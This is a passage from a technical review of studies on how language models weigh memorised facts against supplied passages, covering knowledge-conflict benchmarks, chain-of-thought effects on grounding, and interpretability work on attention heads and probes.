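| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 63% |

With no instruction, most of the models accepted almost any contradiction, no matter how well known the fact was. Telling them to use their own knowledge nearly eliminated this in Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but worked much less well for Llama and DeepSeek.

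That instruction also included a warning that the document "may contain errors", similar to the one in the BanglaCQA prompt, but didn't ask for reasoning steps. Jeripity Venkata doesn't report the thinking settings, so some models may have reasoned anyway, but nothing suggests that they did so only under this instruction. So even without a request for chain of thought, a warning and a clear instruction can change how often a model uses each source by as much as the gains in BanglaCQA.

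Resisting the document is not the same as giving the remembered answer. The last column counts all 100 answers, whereas Jeripity Venkata's headline figures leave out answers that matched neither source. EchoQA, a benchmark discussed below, uses a similar measure called the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = memory answers / (memory answers + passage answers)

Jeripity Venkata's figures imply that Gemini gave 6 answers from the passage, 45 from memory and 49 that matched neither. The memorisation ratio leaves out those 49, so it is 45/51, or 88%, although Gemini gave its remembered answer less than half the time. Some of the 49 may be right but worded differently, because the scoring relied on matching strings of at least six characters.

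Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied both the instruction and the plausibility of the passage. They first looked for questions that a model answered the same way regardless of phrasing, and for which it rejected the alternative answer. One such question concerned the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model attributed the grooves to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradictory passage would attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one to a dance party.

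The models then had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage, answer from memory, report both views, or answer from two conflicting passages without being told which to trust. Contradictions barely affected copying but lowered scores on the other tasks, even when the instructions clearly named the source to use.

When asked to answer from memory, GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, was 89.2% accurate if the passage agreed with what it knew. Its accuracy fell to 33.7% when the passage contained a plausible contradiction and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. When asked to answer from the passage instead, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with what it knew. In both tasks, the source the model was supposed to ignore affected its answers.

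In every task except copying, the models had to write an explanation before choosing from four options. This short chain of thought didn't stop GPT-5.2 from following plausible passages. Sun and colleagues didn't run a version without the explanation, so we can't tell from the result whether writing one made the problem better or worse.

The 33.7% also doesn't mean that GPT-5.2's other answers were all false, because the plausible contradictions came from datasets in which a question can have several acceptable answers, and the scoring counted only the model's original answer as correct. A model that changed its answer after reading a good source would lose marks. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse here than GPT-5.5 did in Jeripity Venkata's test, where the contradictions were random names. Some of those names were absurd, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE given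 as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

The same conflict can distort grading when the grader is a language model. When Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o as a grader, it rejected an answer that faithfully repeated a passage recommending motor oil for toothache, because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than they agreed with each other. BanglaCQA also uses language models to grade answers taken from false passages, so some of the drop in Qwen-2.5's score for passage answers, from 0.88 to 0.79, could come from the graders. That wouldn't explain the gap between the two prompts, though, because the same graders scored both.

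### What a model has already written

Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted contradictions about famous facts much more once they had given their own answer. GPT-5.5 adopted the new answer 98.2% of the time when Jeripity Venkata reported the model's earlier answer in the same message as the contradiction, and 84.0% of the time when the earlier answer appeared as the model's own previous turn.

A chain of thought could have a similar effect if the model writes "a team has 5 players" before it considers the passage. Starting by repeating the passage would do the opposite, so the order could matter. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage increased models' reliance on it about as much as adding an explanation of why it disagreed with the model. However, neither experiment tests this idea on a chain of thought, and a previous conversation turn differs from a reasoning step.

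More resistance is useful only if the model's own answer is right, and these models were often wrong. Without a passage, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 answered 40%. Llama, though, kept right answers more often than wrong ones. When Jeripity Venkata reminded it of its answer in a single message, it gave up that answer 83.0% of the time if it was wrong and 56.6% if it was right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

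### Why older studies disagreed

Jeripity Venkata uses the three situations to reconcile older studies that seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages and found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) had a language model write fluent passages supporting a false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that both studies show how a model treats a passage on its own, and that the results differ because of the quality of the text. A swapped name can clash with the rest of the passage, while a passage written around the false answer is consistent throughout.

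This explanation is plausible but untested. The two studies also used different models, years apart, and Jeripity Venkata never compares swapped and fluent passages on the same questions. The framework's own experiment used single sentences with random names, and most of the models followed them nearly every time. That result doesn't refute the explanation, because a single sentence has no surrounding text for the name to clash with, but it shows that a model can follow a crude substitution.

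The number of passages also matters. Hung-Ting Chen and colleagues (2022) found that models given 50 to 100 retrieved passages fell back on memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the amount of evidence overwhelming the competing memory. When the passages disagree with each other, models tend to prefer the one that matches what they already know.

There is better evidence that models are less likely to abandon a fact when it is well known. In the two-turn test, the odds that a model would adopt the contradicting answer fell by 31% to 40% for each unit increase in the logarithm of page views. The effect was clear for four models and doubtful for Gemini. The paper's discussion section wrongly gives 94.6%, the rate for obscure facts, as the rate at which GPT-5.5 adopts the contradicting answer on famous facts. The correct rate is 71.0%.

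### When a question needs both sources

A passage doesn't have to contradict a model's internal knowledge to interfere with it. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called EchoQA to test this. (This is a different group from the Cheng, Pan and colleagues who tested worked examples on maths problems.) EchoQA distinguishes four ways in which a passage can relate to a fact the model knows, such as that the Earth is spherical:

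| Relation | Passage | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | The Earth is spherical. | What shape is the Earth? |
| Complementary | Z-man was born on Earth. | What shape is the planet where Z-man was born? |
| Conflicting | The Earth is flat. | What shape is the Earth? |
| Irrelevant | The Earth orbits the Sun. | What shape is the Earth? |

Cheng and colleagues first checked that each model knew the relevant fact and dropped the questions where it didn't. All six models then answered with chain of thought, and on scientific questions every model disregarded its own knowledge in more than 60% of cases. Cheng and colleagues give that figure only for science, and they found that models recalled everyday knowledge more readily. Jeripity Venkata cites the figure as if it covered all three kinds of knowledge in the benchmark.

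The complementary questions are the most revealing, because the passage is true and the model needs both sources. In the science set, the passages describe invented organisms based on real ones. The models could choose "unknown", and this is how often they did:

| Model | No passage | Passage | Passage, plus instruction to use own knowledge | Both facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 65.8% | 46.1% | 35.4% | 20.6% |
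| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 59.9% | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.1% | 76.1% | 68.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 23.9% | 62.7% | 23.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18.1% | 58.5% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.3% | 81.3% | 73.6% | 28.6% |

Without the passage, "unknown" is often a sensible answer to a question about an organism that doesn't exist. Five of the six models chose it more often with the passage, even though each then had everything it needed to answer. "Unknown" answers became much less common when the researchers also put the remembered fact in the prompt. The models could usually combine the two facts when both were in the prompt, but they often failed to use the one they had to remember, even with chain of thought.

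Even the "passage" column comes from a prompt that asked the models to combine the passage with their own knowledge. The stronger instruction, which told them that the passage was insufficient, helped every model, but two still chose "unknown" on more than two-thirds of the questions. For conflicting passages, Cheng and colleagues also told the model to write down what it knew before answering. They found that such explicit instructions made models use more of their internal knowledge, but still far from all of it.

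The only reasoning model in the table, o1-preview, was also the only one to choose "unknown" less often when it got the passage. That might mean training a model to reason makes it better at drawing on both sources. But o1-preview had the highest rate of "unknown" answers without the passage, and it differs from the other five models in much more than its chain of thought. Testing a hybrid model with thinking on and off would be a fairer comparison. Jeripity Venkata's test included one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not compare its two modes.

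## Does chain of thought keep a model closer to a passage it should use?

When the passage is true and the user wants an answer based on it, writing out steps could help by making the model go back over the text, or hurt by giving it more chances to bring in outside information. *Lost-in-the-Later*, by Tao and colleagues, concludes that both reasoning models and ordinary models told to think step by step use the passage less. In the paper's comparison of prompts, however, chain of thought made answers slightly more grounded in the passage, even though they included less of it.

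### How CoPE scores an answer

Their method, CoPE (Context and Parametric Evaluation), compares an answer with its passage one fact at a time. GPT-4o first splits both texts into atomic sentences, each stating a single fact. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, then gives each answer sentence a score from 0 to 1. CoPE counts the sentence as grounded if the score is above 0.7.

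The grounding score is the share of the answer that the passage supports:

CK = 100 × Σ I(the passage supports sentence i) / n

Here n is the number of atomic sentences in the answer, and I is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. CoPE also divides the passage into quarters and computes a recall figure for each one:

CR_q = Σ I(quarter q supports sentence i) / |Q_q|

where |Q_q| is the number of atomic sentences in that quarter. Suppose a passage about an imaginary lighthouse has eight atomic sentences, two in each quarter, and a model writes a five-sentence answer:

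| Answer sentence | Support in the passage |
|---|---|
| The lighthouse stands on a small island. | first quarter |
| It dates from 1871. | first quarter |
| It is 32 metres tall. | second quarter |
| Storms often hit this coast. | none |
| Photographers like it. | none |

The passage supports three of the five sentences, so the grounding score is 60%. Recall is 2/2 for the first quarter, 1/2 for the second and 0/2 for each of the other two. The answer uses three of the passage's eight facts, or 37.5%. If the model had stopped after two sentences, its grounding score would have been 100%, but it would have used only 25% of the facts.

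As long as the answer doesn't repeat itself, a simple formula connects the two measures:

share of passage used = grounding score × (answer sentences / passage sentences)

In the example, that is 60% × 5/8 = 37.5%. A model that writes a much shorter answer will almost always use less of the passage, even if the answer follows the passage closely.

Tao and colleagues tested CoPE on answers they assembled from ten supported sentences and five about unrelated topics. The correct score was 66.7%, and CoPE's average in English was 66.9%. This was a fairly easy test, because a sentence about the wrong topic is easier to reject than an unsupported claim about the right one.

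### Do reasoning models use the passage less?

Tao and colleagues gave six models true passages of 20 atomic sentences and asked them to "tell me about" the topic. The two reasoning models had the lowest grounding scores, 49.6 for o3 and 55.3 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-4o scored 72.1, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 73.1. Tao and colleagues suggest that long, step-by-step answers drift from the passage.

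As with o1-preview on EchoQA, other differences between the models could explain the gap, as could answer length. The reasoning models could write up to 2,048 tokens and the others 1,024. A model that used all 20 facts and added 20 of its own would score 50, about the same as o3, while one that used seven facts and added three would score 70. Tao and colleagues report answer lengths only for GPT-4o and the larger Llama model.

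The request didn't forbid outside facts either, and sometimes a model should add them. *LIR³AG* (2025) classifies how models reason when they answer from retrieved passages. In 58.8% of responses, the model reasoned from the passages, and in 39.0% it also used its own knowledge, usually because the passages were irrelevant. CoPE would count those additions as ungrounded, even if the user needed them.

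Like the other models, reasoning models used the start of the passage most and the end least. This pattern barely changed when Tao and colleagues shuffled the sentences for 450 questions, so the models weren't simply using the most important facts, which Wikipedia articles tend to put first.

### More grounded answers that use less of the passage

The prompt comparison is more informative because it keeps the model fixed. These are the grounding scores of Llama 3.2 90B with passages of 50 atomic sentences:

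| Prompt | English | Spanish | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 70.5 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Use only the passage | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| Draw evenly on all parts | 61.5 | 70.2 | 64.0 |
| Both instructions | 78.7 | 79.0 | 77.5 |
| Chain of thought | 73.1 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Chain of thought plus both instructions | 75.1 | 78.3 | 76.9 |

The last two rows of the published table have the same label, chain of thought with both instructions. The first is presumably chain of thought alone, since no other row covers it. Both rows score higher than the plain request in all three languages, which contradicts the paper's early claim that chain of thought produces the lowest grounding. The paper also gives the gain from adding the two instructions to chain of thought as 10 to 15 points, but in the table it is only about 2 to 4.

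Recall fell substantially with chain of thought, and the answers became much shorter. Llama's English answers shrank by two-thirds to three-quarters. For example, if the plain request produced 30 atomic sentences and chain of thought produced 10, then at the grounding scores in the table, the first answer would use about 21 of the passage's 50 facts and the second about 7.

Tao and colleagues attribute the short answers partly to the reasoning steps using up the token budget. But a token limit normally cuts a response off in the middle rather than making the model write a shorter one. The prompt format may be a better explanation. The model has to go through each part of the passage in a "reasoning" field and then write its response in an "answer" field. After listing the relevant facts once, it may not repeat them all. If CoPE scored only the answer field, it would have missed facts that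 the model had used in its reasoning.

How much the lost coverage matters depends on the task. One fact is enough to tell someone when the lighthouse was built, but a summary would leave out most of the passage.

Plain instructions improved grounding more than chain of thought did. Telling Llama to use only the passage and to draw on all of it raised the English grounding score by 8.3 points, compared with 2.7 for chain of thought. It also made recall more even across the passage. Adding chain of thought to those instructions lowered the score by 3.6 points in English and by less than a point in the other two languages. Similar instructions raised the grounding score of meeting summaries from 83.2 to 90.5.

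Tao and colleagues found that better-grounded answers also contained fewer false statements. Some of that relationship comes from the test's design, because the passages and the fact-checking tool's reference material both came from Wikipedia. A sentence that restated the passage would almost always pass the fact check.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, compare the same models with thinking on and off. They give a model a description of a simulated world and ask questions that the simulator can answer exactly. In the simplest worlds, an agent moves around a grid containing objects, doors, fires and floods. Some questions ask about things the description states, such as whether an object is present. Others ask what will happen next, such as which squares will still be passable once the water has spread. Another set of questions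 concerns chess positions. The table shows error rates:

| Task | Sonnet 4.6, off | Sonnet 4.6, on | Opus 4.6, off | Opus 4.6, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: reading what is given | 2.8% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Grid: predicting what follows | 19.7% | 24.0% | 20.1% | 25.2% |
| Chess: reading the position | 33.3% | 10.7% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Chess: predicting after a move | 49.0% | 44.0% | 50.0% | 48.0% |

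In the grid worlds, thinking cut reading errors by more than half but made prediction errors more common. Liu, Gangal and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states, but they don't test that explanation. Thinking doesn't always increase prediction errors, since it reduced them slightly in chess.

Their third setting is closer to ordinary use. The models read a long log of commands and outputs from a software task, then answered questions about it. Sonnet's accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at the highest thinking level, with gains on every type of question. GPT-5.5 also did better overall with thinking. But on questions whose answers weren't in the log, it did best at high effort and worse at low, medium and very high effort than with no thinking.

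Without thinking, a model could write only 256 tokens; with thinking, it could write about 16,000 more. So the test compares long reasoning with almost none, and doesn't show whether a short chain of thought would have done as well as a long one.

Copying exact text is a narrower test of whether a model stays close to its input. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave models lists of at least 200 numbered entries, each with a random code. The model either got the number it had to look up or had to find it by solving a maths problem. With lists of up to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B did as follows:

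| Task | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a given number | 82.2% | 72.9% |
| Solve a problem, then look up the result | 47.6% | 53.4% |

The model did worse with thinking when it only had to copy, and better when it had to calculate first. But with or without thinking, it was much worse at looking up a code after a calculation, a problem that Whitecross and Rahimi call "lost in thought".

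In one trace, the model correctly worked out that it needed entry 2880, listed more than 250 numbers from the table and then gave the wrong code. The researchers cut the trace short and inserted the number exactly as it appeared in the list, so that the model only had to copy the code after it. It gave the same wrong code. When the maths was right, this help brought the thinking mode's accuracy to only 52.5%, so finding the right number was not the main obstacle. Random codes are an unusually strict test, though, because a model can't paraphrase them and one wrong character makes the answer wrong.

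For summaries, the effect seems to depend on the model. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) reports that GPT-5's summaries became less faithful to their sources as its reasoning depth increased, while standard quality measures stayed about the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no steady decline in faithfulness as its thinking budget grew, and its results varied across datasets.

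### When the supplied input is an image

A model can drift away from an image in the same way as from a passage. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models from which other developers had built them. The reasoning models did worse overall on questions about what a picture shows. One, for example, counted three people in a picture of four. Reasoning models trained only with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, did better than those first trained to imitate worked solutions.

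Liu, Xu and colleagues link the errors to weaker attention to the image. But the extra training could have made the models worse at reading images, whether or not they wrote a reasoning trace.

They also varied the length of the reasoning trace within the same model, which comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. As the trace got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell, and questions about what a picture shows needed less reasoning than maths questions. The models did worse with an empty trace than with a normal one, even on questions about the picture. Some reasoning therefore helped these models, which suggests that their training caused at least part of the loss compared with the originals. However, a model trained always to reason may do badly with an empty trace for reasons unrelated to vision. The researchers also changed the length mainly by adjusting the model's internal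 activations, which could affect more than length.

Later work on hybrid image models is also more favourable to thinking. *You Only Think Once* (2026) tests six of them on maths problems with diagrams. In all six, thinking traces that reached an answer were right more often than direct responses. The main problem for the smaller models was traces that never finished, because the model kept rechecking a detail, such as a faint right-angle mark, without seeing it any more clearly. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of thinking, since traces are more likely to finish on easier problems.

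*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that longer traces predicted hallucination in image models. In a random pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer, the hallucinated answer would have the longer trace about 78% of the time. Difficulty could also explain this result, since a hard question can produce both a long trace and a wrong answer, so it doesn't show that shortening the trace would help.

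### Training a trace to quote its passage

If a model's reasoning drifts away from the passage, one remedy is to make it copy the relevant text into the trace. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, call their version CARE. They first trained models on 7,739 worked examples with quotations from the passage placed between special markers. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

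reward = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.2 × quotation

The quotation part checks that the model has used the markers and that everything between them appears in the passage. It doesn't check whether the quotation is relevant. Accuracy is an F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

On four sets of questions with long passages, CARE raised the average F1 score of Llama-3.1 8B from 44.5 to 59.8. On a separate set with counterfactual passages, its score rose from 48.1 to 61.8. Wang, Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B with parts of the method removed, which shows how much the quoting itself contributed:

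| Training | Average of all five sets | Counterfactual set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 58.4 |
| Worked examples with quotations | 48.8 | 59.2 |
| Plus reinforcement learning without the quotation reward | 54.4 | 57.3 |
| Plus the quotation reward | 56.2 | 60.6 |
| Plus harder training questions (full CARE) | 58.4 | 64.6 |

The quotation reward accounts for about 2 of the 10 points gained on average. Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning and harder training questions. But on counterfactual passages, reinforcement learning without the quotation reward left the model about a point worse than before any training, though a drop that small could be noise. Adding the reward more than made up the loss. Better reasoning scores therefore don't guarantee that a model follows its passage more closely.

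Whitecross and Rahimi went further and made misquotation impossible. Once their model opens a quotation, the software blocks every token that wouldn't continue an exact copy of earlier text. Their full training method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, from 81.8 to 92.8. A version without the block scored 72.1 instead of 92.8 at looking up codes after a calculation. But it scored 70.2 instead of 62.2 on questions that required combining several passages, so exact copying hurts performance when the wording doesn't matter.

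A similar approach may work for images. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) reports that a small Gemma 3 model got better at counting and spatial questions after training to tie its reasoning to parts of the picture. It also clearly beat a version trained to think without those links, but that version's reasoning traces kept getting shorter during training, so a bad training run may explain part of the gap.

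Another option is to reward reasoning that follows from the supplied text, whether or not the reasoning quotes it. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) did this with models that search for documents while they reason. It first showed that existing models could answer well without such reasoning. On one set of questions, two models had similar accuracy, 48.0% and 46.8%, but a Claude model judged that the first used the retrieved text properly in 68.5% of its reasoning steps and the second in 25.5%.

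Zhou, Feng and colleagues then trained a model with a small reward for following the text, which they added after the first pass through the training data. The model's average faithfulness score rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and its accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start, faithfulness reached 0.766, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They think the early reward discouraged the model from trying different ways of reasoning.

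The accuracy gain is small, but it appeared again in three repeat runs, which averaged between 44.2% and 44.6%. The faithfulness gain is harder to trust, because the grading model that supplied the reward also produced the final scores. That grader matched a human's judgement on 91 of 100 examples, but the check used traces from before the new training, so it did not test whether the grader stays accurate on a model trained to score well with it.

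## What happens inside the network when a model reasons step by step?

Test scores show which answer a model gives, but not which parts of the network produced it. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the hidden state twice. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, with each head giving every earlier token a weight. Then a feed-forward block processes each token's hidden state separately. Earlier research suggests these blocks store many of the facts a model has learned. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

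Activation patching tests what a component does. Suppose a model answers "the Danube" after a true passage about Vienna and "the Rhine" after a counterfactual one. A researcher can run the model on the counterfactual passage but replace one head's output with what that head produced for the true passage. If the answer changes to "the Danube", that head carries information that helps decide between the rivers. Researchers can also knock out a head by replacing its output with zeros or an average, then measure how much the answers change.

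### Following a trace through Llama-2 7B

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, used both methods to study few-shot chain of thought in Llama-2 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Their problems were about invented creatures. In one, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to say whether Max is bright. The prompt also contains six worked examples. They divided each sentence of the trace into two subtasks, choosing how to start it and completing it, for a total of ten subtasks.

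| Sentence in the trace | How the model completes it | Do heads collect the answer from the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a lempus. | copies a statement from the question | no |
| Lempuses are tumpuses. | copies a statement from the question | no |
| Max is a tumpus. | combines two statements | yes |
| Tumpuses are bright. | copies a statement from the question | no |
| Max is bright. | combines two statements | yes |

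The groups of heads used for choosing, copying and combining overlapped heavily, although the researchers had expected them to be separate. The heads that mattered for combining statements could handle the other subtasks too. With 475 to 663 heads knocked out, depending on the subtask, the model still completed 88% to 100% of the steps it had originally got right.

To see when the model starts using the prompt, Dutta and colleagues gave each head a context-abidance score. They converted the head's output at each token into the most likely word, as if the network ended there. The score is the share of tokens for which that word follows the token somewhere in the prompt. For example, if a head's output at "are" converts to "tumpuses", it counts because the prompt contains "are tumpuses". A common phrase such as "are people" doesn't count. "Tumpuses" would hardly ever have appeared in the training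 data, so such a match almost certainly comes from the prompt.

Scores rose after the 16th layer, halfway through the network. Before that, the heads' outputs mostly reflected word pairs common in the training data. All the heads that wrote the answer to a subtask were also in the 16th layer or later.

The first half of the network does use the prompt, though. Dutta and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from the hidden states for two creatures, whether the prompt connected them. It worked best at around layers 10 to 15, so the earlier layers had already combined information from different parts of the prompt. The change around the 16th layer may be that this information becomes readable as a next word.

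Dutta and colleagues then traced where the answers came from by following the strongest attention links back from the heads that wrote them. They found several routes operating at once. In one problem, the model had written "Stella is impus. Impus is jompus. Stella is" and needed "jompus" next. Four heads took the answer from the question and four from the trace. Other routes led to the exemplars, where the same word might have played a different role, but these routes became less common as the trace went on.

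This is good evidence that the model reads its own trace. But Dutta and colleagues didn't measure how many answers would change if the model couldn't read it, because they left all the routes switched on while mapping them. They did this because other parts of a network often compensate when one is removed.

The experiment provides even less evidence about factual recall. The model has no stored facts about lempuses that could conflict with the prompt, so the "training" side of the change at the 16th layer consists of word associations. Dutta and colleagues also left out the feed-forward blocks, where models probably store facts. Llama-2 7B is old and small, and it got every step right on only 35.9% of these problems.

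The model did better, at 52.5%, on problems that made false claims about real animals, such as that vertebrates are carnivores. Perhaps the invented words were harder to handle than the contradictions. But Dutta and colleagues used the problems with false claims only to calculate average outputs for their knockouts, and didn't trace how the model solved them.

### Which heads favour memory and which favour the prompt?

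In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models statements that contradicted real facts. For example, they told a model that the capital of France is Rome, then asked it for the capital of France. They kept only questions the model could answer correctly without the false statement.

In GPT-2 XL, attention in the middle and late layers brought the answer to the end of the prompt. When the model had answered "Paris", blocking the last token's attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely. Blocking its attention to "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely. So the false statement also helped the model recall the true answer by naming the country.

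In Jin and colleagues' study, some late attention heads, called memory heads, pushed models towards the remembered answer. Others, called context heads, pushed them towards the answer in the prompt. Knocking out context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models. Knocking out memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

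They chose the heads using questions about capitals, then tried the same knockouts on other kinds of question. The table shows the share of remembered answers before and after they knocked out context heads:

| Question | GPT-2 XL, before | GPT-2 XL, after | LLaMA2-7B, before | LLaMA2-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 59.2% | 97.9% | 46.3% | 98.1% |
| Official language | 42.2% | 74.4% | 18.8% | 73.7% |
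| Country | 37.2% | 50.9% | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| Continent | 41.5% | 53.1% | 30.9% | 90.5% |

The heads clearly do something general, although the effect on GPT-2 XL was much smaller for countries and continents. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether the knockouts damaged the models' other abilities. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) also points out that their method of finding heads examines each one in isolation and can miss heads that work together.

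Attention heads do not divide cleanly into memory heads and context heads. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared one-sentence contradictions with coherent paragraphs supporting the same false answer. Knocking out one head in a Gemma model raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 after a single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after a paragraph. The effects of two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

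Combining knockouts also had unpredictable effects. After a false paragraph, the probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. The best single knockout raised it to 0.12 and the best three together raised it to 0.24, but the best ten together raised it only to 0.14.

Li, Chen and Tong explain how one head can do both jobs using a simplified transformer with two layers, trained to recall facts and to copy from its input. It gives the remembered answer when

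exp(C2) × C4 > exp(C1) × C3

C1 controls how much attention goes to the word the model could copy, and C2 how much goes to the subject of the question. C3 and C4 control how strongly the head then outputs the copied word and the stored fact. If C1 is 2, C2 is 1, and C3 and C4 are equal, copying outweighs the stored fact by about 7.4 to 2.7. C4 would need to be about 2.7 times C3 to make up the difference. Real models have many more heads and layers, but the formula shows why no part of the network has to handle only memory or only the prompt.

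To control the balance, their own method records the outputs of selected heads in one run, then adds scaled versions of them in a second run. When the Gemma model was given false paragraphs, this raised its average accuracy across six kinds of fact from 0.2% to 73.4%. Jin and colleagues' method reached 42.4%.

Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as these interventions. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on false statements about capitals and other facts. When the prompt asked "What is the capital of [country]?", Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. When the prompt instead continued "Of course, the capital of [country] is", the model gave the remembered capital 95.0% of the time. A result from one wording is therefore weak evidence of how much a model relies on memory in general.

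Fouilhé and colleagues also converted hidden states into word probabilities at every layer. For the France example, they would calculate

gap = log P(Rome) − log P(Paris)

In all the model families, the gap became decisive only in the second half of the network. This agrees with Dutta and colleagues' result on invented creatures. However, both studies converted hidden states into words before the last layer, which could miss information that the earlier layers hold in another form.

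An answer can also appear partway through the network and then disappear. *CoRect* (2026) reports that the correct answer was present internally in over 56% of a model's errors. In one case, the middle layers strongly favoured 111, but the model answered 5. Some of these changes may be normal steps in working out an answer, as the paper acknowledges.

Feed-forward blocks may cause some of the losses. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments that found two reasons models depart from a passage: heads that should copy its content fail to retain it, and feed-forward blocks overwrite it with stored knowledge.

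### Can researchers detect a conflict in hidden states?

If a passage contradicts a model's internal knowledge, the model's hidden states may show the conflict before it answers. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) introduces ProbeRAG, which looks for such conflicts with a probe. This small classifier takes the model's hidden state for one statement as input and predicts whether the statement contradicts the model's internal knowledge.

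The researchers trained the probe on pairs of facts, one original and one altered. On new examples from the same dataset, probes for three models were 96.5% to 98.4% accurate. On three other datasets, they were 79.6% to 88.8% accurate.

ProbeRAG first removes irrelevant statements from the passage. It then marks the ones that the probe flags and trains the model to pay more attention to them. On one set of questions, better probes led to better answers from Llama-3.1-8B:

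| Probe | Probe accuracy | F1 score of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 61.7 |
| Random | 49.6% | 60.3 |
| Weak | 56.4% | 65.7 |
| Standard | 86.7% | 74.4 |
| Strong | 87.4% | 76.3 |

The probe found something useful, but it's less clear that it detected conflict with this model's own knowledge. The altered facts in the probe's training data were also false, so it could have learned to flag statements that are merely false or unfamiliar. The paper also describes conflicting and matching statements as linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary could divide their hidden states. But its main evidence is a plot from a non-linear method, and the standard probe has three layers, so neither demonstrates linear separability.

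On questions with several altered facts, the full ProbeRAG method raised Llama's F1 score from 28.0 to 89.2. Without the probe, the score still reached 81.4, so the probe accounts for only part of this improvement.

ProbeRAG checks statements from a passage, not the model's reasoning about them. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea, probing each token of a long reasoning trace for conflicts between an image, a text and the model's internal knowledge. Tokens showing a conflict are extremely rare, so the researchers had to give them extra weight in training. Otherwise the probe could have scored well by always predicting "no conflict".

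Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, measured the balance between memory and the passage as models wrote explanations. They tested versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion weights. Using activation patching, they found two directions in the hidden states, one associated with answers from memory and one with answers from the passage. For each token, they calculated

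memory share = p / (p + c)

where p and c are the sizes of the hidden state's components in the memory and passage directions. If p is 3 and c is 2, the memory share is 60%.

The models generally used both memory and the passage, with a slight preference for memory. When the two conflicted, the hidden states moved closer to the passage direction as the model approached its final answer. Chain of thought made the use of the two sources more balanced and often reduced alignment with memory. Explanations that the researchers classed as hallucinated aligned strongly with memory, and intervening on the memory direction reduced hallucination. The researchers contrast these explanations with ones that were faithful to the passage, so "ungrounded" may be a better word than "hallucinated".

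This is the most direct evidence about how chain of thought changes the balance between a model's memory and the passage it is given. But the memory share is relative, so it can fall either because the model recalls less or because it uses the passage more. It is also unclear how the measure should treat a fact that the model recalled earlier in its trace.

### Can a model copy a fact it has just recalled?

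Once a model has written "Vienna lies on the Danube" in its trace, it could copy the river's name into its answer instead of recalling it again.

Another experiment by Jin and colleagues makes this plausible. They gave GPT-2 XL a true statement about a capital followed by a false one. The model chose the true answer 97.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% when it saw only the false statement. Blocking attention to different parts of the prompt showed that the model was now copying the answer from the true statement instead of recalling it from the country's name, as it had when it saw only the false statement. Internal knowledge probably still helped it choose which statement to copy, but the true one always came first, so the order may have helped too.

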